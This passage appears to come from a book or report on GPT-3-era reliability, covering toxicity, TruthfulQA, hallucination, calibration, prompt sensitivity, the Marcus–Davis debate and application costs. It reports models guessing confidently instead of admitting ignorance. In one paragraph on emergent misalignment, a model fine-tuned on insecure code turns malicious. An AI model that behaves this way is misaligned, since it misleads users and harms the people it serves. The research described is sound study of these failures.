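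A plausible completion can also be offensive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) cut about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and used the first halves as prompts. They ran davinci 25 times on each prompt, for up to 20 tokens, and scored the completions for toxicity with Perspective, which estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. At least one of the 25 completions was toxic for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

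If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would mean about a 2.7% chance per attempt. The risk surely varies between prompts, so the true average must be higher. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later Google model, points out that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application. It also found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

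Gehman and colleagues' "non-toxic" prompts were more likely than ordinary text to lead into something toxic, however. To get enough toxic material, they drew equal numbers of sentences from four levels of toxicity, so half of the full sentences were toxic, while only 22% of the first halves were. More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore have come from sentences that turned toxic later. Some stopped just before the insult, with words such as "full of". Perspective's scores are also sometimes wrong, and tend to be too high for text that mentions minorities. The rate would probably have been lower for a shop whose customers write polite messages, and could have been much higher if they were angry.

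### TruthfulQA and popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for cases where a model would repeat people's mistakes. They distinguished two reasons for a false answer. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few people would write that answer, so the model had failed to learn from its training text. But when it answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, it had learned a false claim that many people write. They called this second kind of false answer an imitative falsehood. Larger models should make fewer calculation errors but more imitative falsehoods.

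Their test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, all written so that some people would answer them wrongly. The researchers gave the models OpenAI's question-answering prompt, with no examples from the test, and set the temperature to zero. They marked the answers themselves, counting an answer as true if it avoided stating anything false, so "I have no comment" was true but not informative.

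| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| The same, with a "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| The same, with a "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

A person with internet access gave 94% true answers, and 87% that were both true and informative.

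Larger models were less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Much of the decline came from larger models giving fewer answers that were true but didn't answer the question. Among informative answers, roughly one in five was true at every size. Users were still worse off with the larger models, because the share of answers that were informative but false rose from about 58% to 79%.

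The researchers also built the test in a way that puts the largest model at a disadvantage. They tried their early questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. On those, the largest GPT-3 did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model, though still worse than the two smallest. So the filtering may explain the final drop in scores, from the 6.7-billion-parameter model to the largest.

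Lin and colleagues had three better arguments that the models were imitating human text. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which other researchers had trained on similar text, also did worse at the largest size, though nobody had used their answers to filter the questions. Rewording the questions made little difference to the scores. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions did not explain their worse results on the originals.

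On a multiple-choice version of the test, the trend reversed at the largest size of DeepMind's Gopher, 280 billion parameters, although the improvement was very slow. Results also depended on the layout of the questions. The original multiple-choice test scored each answer separately by its probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) instead listed the possible answers in the prompt and had the model choose a letter, and larger models no longer did worse. A list of lettered options looks like an exam, which may help for the same reason an answer-key heading does.

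The "helpful" prompt raised the share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1% with no change to the weights. Most of that gain came from non-committal replies, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only three percentage points. A developer could therefore prompt GPT-3 to avoid repeating a myth much more easily than to give the correct answer.

### Inventing facts

A model can also state falsehoods that nobody has written. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

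A base model can predict text as well as possible and still state a falsehood. The words "was born on" are nearly always followed by a date, so the model gives dates almost all of the probability. If the training text never mentioned the person's birthday, the model has no pattern to infer it from, and its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over the year. A date sampled from that spread has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

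Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this should happen from the number of facts that appear only once in the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If so many people appear only once, there must be many others who have not appeared yet, and Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about them. A model that writes about birthdays as the collection does will therefore have to supply a date it has never seen about 20% of the time. It should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training text was true.

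Their general result compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of errors, then

$$\text{error rate when writing}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{error rate when judging}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

For birthdays the model has never seen, its judgments are no better than coin tosses, so it errs half the time, and doubling that rate gives 100%. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if a model gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, and training would tend to make that correction.

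A model can escape the bound if δ is large. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and declining the rest.

This theory covers inventions but not myths. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework it builds on counts any statement in the body of documents as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, only if it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. The claim about seven years of bad luck would count as a fact if the documents contained it. TruthfulQA and the birthday argument therefore describe separate sources of error, and a raw model trained on the web has both.

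References are especially easy to invent. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) links fabricated citations to models' tendency to favour common tokens, since a reference assembled from common names and title words looks just like a real one. One early user got GPT-3 to attach a Wikipedia link to each answer. Many of the links worked, but the model had written them the same way as the answers, without reading the pages.

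### Calibrated probabilities and confident prose

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of Anthropic's language models on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. The models had up to 52 billion parameters and were mostly used without training beyond text prediction. When the prompt labelled the answer options with letters, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples.

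A base model can give the right answer a sensible probability and still produce text that sounds completely certain. The uncertainty is in the probabilities of the possible completions, and the user sees only one sample. GPT-3 predicted how text would continue, and reference works state birthdays as plain facts, so it did too, whether it gave the date a probability of 99% or 1 in 365.

A developer using davinci could look at the log-probabilities, but they were hard to read as confidence because the same answer can take many forms. "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability, so each may look doubtful even when the model strongly favours Washington. Lettered options avoid this because each answer is a single token. Calibration can also be measured against what people write or against what is true. If a model gives the myth in the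 earlier example 70%, that matches how often people write it but is far too high as the probability that the myth is true.

A base model says "I don't know" less often than the uncertainty in its probabilities would suggest. People who don't know an answer rarely publish a page about it, so an admission of ignorance is an unlikely continuation. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model didn't choose that option often enough. Giving it 20 worked examples didn't help.

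A second request worked better. The model first answered a question, then got a new prompt with the question, its answer and two options, true and false. Answers it rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct much more often than its answers in general. It needed examples to do this well, since without them its estimates mostly stayed near 50%. Showing it several of its own attempts at once also helped, at least with short answers. Nobody ran this experiment on davinci, but users found that davinci would decline nonsense questions if the prompt made clear that it should.

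A model's admission of ignorance is also generated text, and it can be wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model admitted ignorance when asked directly, then made up a detailed answer when the question was worded the other way.

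### Guessing after further training

Later training can worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in their models after training on human preferences. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored those models' calibration, which suggests that the training had exaggerated the differences in probability between answers but mostly preserved their ranking.

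Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 0.9.

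Guessing was still common among leading models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But at maximum effort, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis had found rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These models contain far more factual knowledge than GPT-3, so they have fewer gaps in which to guess. The spread from 4% to 59% supports Kalai and colleagues' view that a model's makers can decide how much it guesses once it is no longer a pure predictor.

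### Characters with goals

In a 2022 essay, Janus proposed a way of thinking about all these failures that treats models such as GPT-3 as simulators. On this account, the model produces characters that may have goals, beliefs and something to hide, but it has none of these itself. It applies the same rule of prediction to a careful doctor, a conspiracy theorist and a sloppy programmer, and the prompt determines which of them appears. Asking whether GPT-3 wants to help therefore confuses the model with the characters it produces.

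Murray Shanahan, Reynolds and McDonell made a similar case in 2023, two years after Reynolds and McDonell's experiments with translation prompts. They described language models as playing roles, and used the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a model has nowhere to keep such a choice between turns. If the user asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. In their view, the model keeps many possible characters open at once, and each new token rules some of them out.

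The experiments above fit this account well. The same weights gave 58.1% true answers after one prompt and 12.5% after another, as expected if the first led the model to imitate a cautious speaker and the second a credulous one. Codex wrote buggier programs when the earlier code suggested a careless author. Astral Codex Ten quotes a scene in which fictional wizards seem to work out that they are inside a text generator. The scene shows that GPT-3 could write a character who talks that way, but it is poor evidence of self-awareness, because Janus chose among many branches at each step and the article quoted the best parts.

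The account explains some other failures badly, such as GPT-3's trouble with reversing words, since no plausible character could write a poem but not spell a word backwards. It can also explain too much, because for almost any output one can invent a character who would have produced it. The account is most useful when it predicts which change to the prompt will help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected in 2023 that predicting what someone will write is a different task from writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict them. Training therefore pushes a predictor towards abilities that none of the people it imitates have, and thinking of the model as a set of human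 characters may obscure this.

The model may also have some knowledge of its own. Kadavath and colleagues took two models of similar ability that had learned from different text and trained them to estimate which questions they could answer. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small and came after extra training, but no human author could have supplied that information. Chen and colleagues, more cautious than either side, thought Codex was better described as trying to continue its prompt than as trying to help, and added that it was unclear to what extent such a model could have intentions.

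Researchers revived the idea in 2025 to explain a strange result in later chatbots. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. About 20% of the model's replies to a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming were then malicious. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it for a security class. One natural reading is that the first set of examples pointed to a character who harms people, and the second to a teacher. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic applied this reasoning to chatbots generally. They proposed that text prediction teaches a model a large cast of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They left open whether anything in such a model other than the character it plays has goals.

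## What a failed prompt proves

When davinci failed a task, the cause could be the model, the prompt, the sampling or someone's reading of the result. Researchers measured how much the last three mattered, while users and critics argued over what a failure or a success showed about the model.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative, with four labelled reviews in the prompt as examples. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, changing the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems. In one prompt with two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came second.

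The largest model was steadier, but only on some tasks. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested it with two sets of four examples, each in 12 orders. The standard deviation of its scores was 0.6 points on film reviews and 7.3 points on a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

Developers could not count on saving money by finding a good order of examples on a small model and reusing it on davinci. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the orders that suited the 2.7-billion-parameter model and those that suited the largest. But they measured this on film reviews, where all orders worked about equally well on the largest model, so its ranking of them was probably mostly noise. Their GPT-2 results are more worrying, because one order scored 88.7% on the biggest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next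 size down. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that the order of examples still has a significant effect in newer models and that orders which work well everywhere are hard to find.

### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to GPT-3's bias towards answers that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". If the last two examples in a shop's prompt were both billing questions, unclear messages would tend to go to Billing.

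These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but an even higher one for positive reviews. Raising the probability required to count a review as positive from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. The model had separated the reviews well, but the usual 50% cutoff hid this.

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues estimated it without any by putting "N/A" where the new review would go. "N/A" is neither praise nor criticism, so an unbiased prompt should give each label 50%. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it gets for "N/A":

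$$\text{score}(\text{label})=\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{examples, new review})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{examples, “N/A”})}$$

Suppose the model gives a new review a 55% probability of being positive:

| Label | New review | "N/A" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.89 |
| Negative | 0.45 | 0.382 | 1.18 |

The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the division moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues called this calibration, meaning an adjustment like zeroing a scale rather than matching confidence to accuracy.

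These are the largest model's scores with four examples, averaged over five sets of examples, with the standard deviation after each:

| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News stories, four topics | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Questions, six types | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Whether one text follows from another (CB) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
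| Recalling facts | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

On news stories, a correction that took a few extra requests and a division raised the score by 25 points, a gap that had looked like missing ability. The same correction did not improve recall of facts, at least with four examples in the prompt.

It also assumes that a message with no content should be equally likely to get any label. If 80% of a shop's messages are about deliveries, this assumption would send too many unclear ones to other departments. The choice of neutral text also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 69.1% with "the" in place of "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man.", and strings of random letters did about as well as "the man.". *Calibration in Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes a later version that uses random words from the task's own texts, but notes that it can also fail if it estimates the bias inaccurately.

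Lu and colleagues looked instead for better orders for the examples in the prompt. Most bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. They had the model write its own test inputs, then chose orders that avoided lopsided or overconfident answers on them. This method needs no extra labelled data. However, it raised the largest model's score at identifying subjective sentences only from 71.2% to 75.0%, and changed little on most other tasks.

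### Synonyms that compete for probability

A model can also get a question wrong because it prefers a synonym of the right answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a multiple-choice question offers "computer", which is correct, and "typewriter", and the model gives "PC" a probability of 0.45, "typewriter" 0.20 and "computer" 0.15. "Typewriter" wins because "PC" isn't an option, even though "computer" and "PC" together have three times its probability.

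Their remedy divides each option's probability by how likely that option is in this kind of task generally, much as Brown and colleagues had done on three tests. It can't fix every wrong answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted wordings can change the result only if their combined probability is larger than the gap between the top two options. The gap here is 0.05, so "PC" matters, but a model that gave "typewriter" 0.70 would be wrong regardless of the unlisted wordings.

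### What a success can prove

Early users of GPT-3 had a maxim that sampling can show that a model knows something but can't show that it doesn't. One of them, Arram Sabeti, wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. To demonstrate this, he had GPT-3 begin stories under the same invented title and author, changing only the line above them. He judged the stories introduced as "award winning" better than those introduced with "plz enjoy". He avoided cherry-picking by printing the first five stories from each prompt, but he knew which prompt had produced each story when he judged them.

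WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, gave the maxim stronger support. GPT-3 had scored no better than chance on it in Brown and colleagues' tests. In August 2020, a developer split the question into steps. The prompt quoted a character called Tom using the word in the first sentence and had davinci supply another word for it. Davinci then did the same for the second sentence, with its first answer still in the prompt. A final prompt attributed the two definitions to Tom and Jerry and asked whether they were "basically saying the same thing".

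Davinci got 69% of 638 practice questions right this way, with 72% on nouns and 65% on verbs. Users later reported a result above 70%, which is true only of the nouns. Brown and colleagues' prompt had scored 55.3% on the practice questions. Writing out the intermediate steps probably helped, as with arithmetic.

Researchers were slow to learn of this. Tabasi, Rezaee and Pilehvar (2022) still wrote in *Exploiting Language Model Prompts Using Similarity Measures* that no few-shot method, including GPT-3's, did meaningfully better than guessing on WiC. They blamed how researchers had set up the prompts rather than a lack of knowledge in the models, and their own similarity-based method matched fully trained systems.

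*So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do* (Brockman, 2023) tried new prompts that also had the model write out the meanings first. Davinci reached 60% at best with ten examples, and 47% with none. The prompt that got 60% from davinci got 61% from text-davinci-001, 39% from text-davinci-002 and 68% from text-davinci-003. Anyone who tried that prompt only on text-davinci-002 would have underestimated the model, since another prompt got 65% from it.

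The maxim overstates what a success proves, however. If a question has two possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. One correct answer proves something only if guessing was unlikely to produce it. The prompt may also supply part of the solution. In the WiC experiment, a person had worked out that the task should be split into definitions and a comparison. Davinci could carry out those steps, but the result doesn't suggest that it would have found them itself. In the extreme case, a prompt that contains the answer will nearly always succeed.

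### Grape juice and a bathing suit

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used failures to argue that GPT-3 did not understand the world. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, gave one failure for each of six kinds of reasoning. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers wears an expensive bathing suit to court, and a bailiff simply shows him in. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns only how words relate to other words.

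For *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis first tried their prompts in the game AI Dungeon, which ran on some version of GPT-3, because OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3 itself. They dropped every prompt that the game handled well and kept no record of how many there were. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, then ran the remaining prompts on GPT-3, most of them once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7.

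Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs of GPT-3. These runs were the basis of their article, although some of GPT-3's defenders have described them as a later retest that exposed the critics' mistake. The defenders are right that GPT-3 handled nearly half of the runs well, even though AI Dungeon had failed on every prompt. A failure in the game was therefore poor evidence about GPT-3. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and then kept the ones that the game got wrong.

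They published all the runs, which show that two of the article's six failures were successes at the other temperature. In one, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3 went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at zero it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which the researchers accepted. In the other, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At zero, GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half, while at 0.7 the host took the table apart. The grape juice prompt, by contrast, led to death, illness or at least alarm in all four runs, two of which had a small typing error in the prompt.

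GPT-3's ending to the grape juice story may still reflect the conventions of fiction more than what it had learned about juice. In a story, a character's inability to smell a drink suggests that something is wrong with it, so a bad end is a reasonable prediction. When Marcus and Davis instead presented the story as a question about dangerous mixtures, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". One correct choice between two options is weak evidence of knowledge, but Marcus and Davis objected on other grounds, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which wording will give the right answer.

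In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reran the six printed failures on a later version of GPT-3. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* counts four of the new answers as clearly right and one as half right. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 of their prompts on text-davinci-002, which had instruction training. They judged 50% of the answers successful, compared with 45% in 2020. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. For a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, the 2020 model correctly gave seven as the number now on the log, while the 2022 model gave five.

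Alexander's test could not have found such a decline, because he reran only failures. If nothing had improved and every prompt still had a 45% chance of success, rerunning six earlier failures would produce at least four successes about a quarter of the time. Both models' answers were also partly random, so a single run is weak evidence about any one prompt.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, answered that the exact prompts don't matter, only whether failures of the same kind keep appearing. That is a better standard, but it also requires knowing how often the model fails. A model that fails on 5% of questions has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60, so a critic who tries enough questions will almost certainly find a failure to publish. Enthusiasts had the same advantage when they posted their best results. Participants in the online discussion *Replicating the replication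 crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that critics also shared failures caused by bad prompts or settings.

### Whether text can teach meaning

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a model trained only on text has access to only one side of that relation, the language. Their argument doesn't depend on particular failures.

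They illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns to predict their messages so well that it can take the place of one of them. One day the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models stitch words together according to probability without any reference to meaning.

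No test score can refute this argument as a claim about meaning. The questions and answers in a test are also text, so a high score may show only that the model has learned which words belong together. Readers automatically connect the words to real bears and sticks, so they can easily credit the model with a connection it lacks. If meaning requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate, better answers alone can't supply it.

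The bear story also includes a prediction about behaviour, which tests can support or weaken. The octopus read the messages of two people, while GPT-3 trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including many descriptions of animals, tools and injuries. How much such text conveys about the physical world is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by kind of knowledge. *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (Collier, Liu and Shareghi, 2022) tested this by comparing versions of GPT-3 with people on separate categories of common-sense relations.

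A developer can leave open whether GPT-3 means anything by its words. A program that reliably sends complaints about double charges to Billing is useful either way. But the developer needs to know how often the program will fail, and neither the octopus thought experiment nor a list of striking failures provides that number.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

A single convincing success shows that a model has an ability, but if any prompt may count, failed prompts can't prove that it lacks one, because there are too many to test. With 50,257 possible tokens at each position, the number of possible 2,000-token prompts has more than 9,000 digits. Developers had the more limited problem of picking a working prompt from a few candidates, with a few labelled examples to test them on.

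Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested how well one can choose a prompt with only a few labelled examples. They objected that earlier researchers had reported results as few-shot after choosing their prompts with large sets of extra labelled questions, which a developer with only five labelled examples would not have. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had compared wordings and numbers of examples this way.

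Perez and colleagues used facts such as Dante's birthplace, with 41 kinds of fact and about 12 wordings for each. In their main method, cross-validation, they hid one of five examples, put the other four in the prompt, and recorded how much probability the model gave to the hidden answer. They repeated this for each example and chose the wording with the best average. They also averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples, so that a lucky order could not decide the result.

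On average, the chosen wording scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, closing 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. About 5% of the time, its choice did 40% worse than the average wording. Having up to 40 labelled examples did not clearly help, although the researchers could afford to test that only on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

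These results cover two statistical methods of selection, and Perez and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better. Reading the completions, as Reynolds and McDonell did with their translations, can also lead to a better prompt. But a person who judges completions is also supplying labels, even if nobody writes them down.

Choosing the best of several prompts by their test scores also overstates how accurate the chosen prompt is. Suppose a shop tries 12 prompts on the same 25 messages, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. The best one will score about 76% by luck alone, so the shop will expect 76% on new messages and get 60%. Such luck can't explain the WiC result, because the best of 12 prompts that do no better than chance would score only about 53% on 638 questions.

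### Existence, discovery and reliability

Much of the dispute came from treating three claims as one. The first is that some prompt gets the model to do a task. The second is that a builder can find such a prompt with the time and examples available. The third is that the prompt works reliably on new inputs. The early users' maxim concerns the first claim, while Marcus and Davis' warning that "you can never really trust what it says" concerns the third. Both can be true of the same model, and for davinci on WiC they were:

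| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Davinci on WiC |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt works | A score well above guessing on many questions | 69% of 638 questions |
| A builder can find it | A prompt chosen with few labelled examples does well | One developer found it within two months of the API's launch, but researchers still reported chance-level results in 2022 |
| It works reliably | Few errors on inputs that played no part in choosing the prompt | About three answers in ten were wrong |

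The third claim takes the most testing to support. If a prompt handles 100 new messages without an error, its true error rate could still be about 3%, since a prompt with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 messages without an error. The test messages must also resemble the ones that will arrive later, and the test must be repeated if the model changes.

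Few-shot prompting was attractive because it seemed to need only a handful of labelled examples. A shop that labels 300 messages to check its prompt loses much of that advantage. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should count the examples used to check a prompt as part of the method's data, and compare the method with one that trains on all of that data.

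## What builders had to put around the model

A developer who couldn't make davinci reliable could still sell a useful product if another part of the product caught the errors. Much of the work in a GPT-3 application therefore happened outside the model. Code chose what to put in the prompt and checked the completions, and often a person decided which completions to use.

### One request, step by step

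Suppose a shop wants drafts of replies to its customers' emails, and a customer complains that her parcel is a week late. The shop's program searches its records for the three old emails most like hers, together with the replies that staff wrote, and for the relevant passage of the delivery policy. A template joins all this into one prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
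| A heading that introduces the shop's replies to customers | 20 | The kind of document to continue |
| A passage from the delivery policy | 250 | Facts that are not in the weights |
| Three old emails with good replies | 540 | The expected tone, length and layout |
| The new email | 120 | The case to deal with |
| Labels and separators, ending in "Reply:" | 20 | The point where the reply begins |

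OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes two search services sold as part of the API. "Answers" searched a customer's documents and added relevant text to the prompt, and "Classifications" did the same with labelled examples. A shop may have thousands of answered emails but room in the prompt for only a few, so it makes sense to pick the ones closest to the new email. OpenAI wrote that Classifications often matched the best fine-tuned models, but gave no scores.

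Retrieved text helps only if the search finds the right passage. If the search returns last year's policy, the model will probably give the delivery times from that policy.

The program requests five completions of up to 150 tokens each and uses the separator between examples as the stop sequence, so generation ends when the model produces that separator. In Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), Miguel Grinberg used the label "Human:" as a stop sequence for a chatbot. He had designed the bot in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, which added the labels and kept the transcript for him. The API did neither, and the code exported from the Playground defined the two labels but never used them, so Grinberg had to write the code for both tasks himself.

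The shop now has five drafts. Ordinary code can reject any that mention an order number missing from the records or promise a refund that only a manager can approve. The program can rank the rest by log-probability, as "best_of" did, but this favours the most predictable draft. Grinberg found no good use for "best_of" because he could not tell how it selected the best response.

Builders then needed a filter for offensive or dangerous text, which the training loss did not discourage. OpenAI's filter labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. CJW, a fiction writer who tried the beta, got warnings for innocent words such as "high" and for a horror story that mentioned killing.

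Finally, an employee reads the remaining drafts. She corrects one and sends it, or deletes them all and writes her own. She supplies the standard of success, because she can judge whether a reply is true and solves the customer's problem.

### What a request cost

OpenAI charged for tokens in both the prompt and the completion. It warned on its pricing page that requesting several completions multiplied the completion tokens. The shop's 950-token prompt counts once, so a request for five completions of up to 150 tokens each uses at most 950 + 5 × 150 = 1,700 tokens.

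The first price plans took effect on 1 October 2020 (Synced, 2020). A developer could pay $100 a month for 2 million tokens or $400 for 10 million. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*, each additional thousand tokens cost 8 cents on the smaller plan and 6 cents on the larger one. The free trial ended after three months or 100,000 tokens, enough for 58 of the shop's requests.

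| Date | Model or plan | Price per million tokens | Cost of the shop's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | GPT-3, $100 plan | $50 | 8.5 cents |
| October 2020 | GPT-3, $400 plan | $40 | 6.8 cents |
| August 2022 | davinci | $60 | 10.2 cents |
| September 2022 | davinci | $20 | 3.4 cents |
| March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | $2 | 0.34 cents |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 for the prompt, $1.20 for the completion | 0.11 cents |

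The last column assumes that every model would need the same number of tokens. In *The OpenAI API is now more affordable*, OpenAI employee Angela (2022) attributed the September 2022 price cut to models that had become more efficient to run. In *OpenAI*, a short post, the programmer Simon Willison put the price of gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of text-davinci-003's. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Luna was the cheapest version of GPT-5.6.

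Early prices limited how much checking builders could afford. TechTalks' *What does it take to create a GPT-3 product?* describes Copysmith, which wrote advertisements and product descriptions. Its $500 monthly plan provided about 20,000 pieces of text, or 2.5 cents each. At davinci's price of $60 per million tokens, 2.5 cents bought about 400 tokens, including both prompt and completion. If a customer used the whole allowance, the plan's revenue could not have covered long prompts and five drafts per piece. The smaller curie model cost a tenth as much, but its drafts would presumably have been worse.

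### When more drafts help

If one draft in five is good, ten drafts contain at least one good one 89% of the time. This helps only if somebody can recognise it. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are good, *a* the share of good drafts that a checker accepts, and *b* the share of bad drafts that it accepts by mistake. The share of accepted drafts that are really good is then

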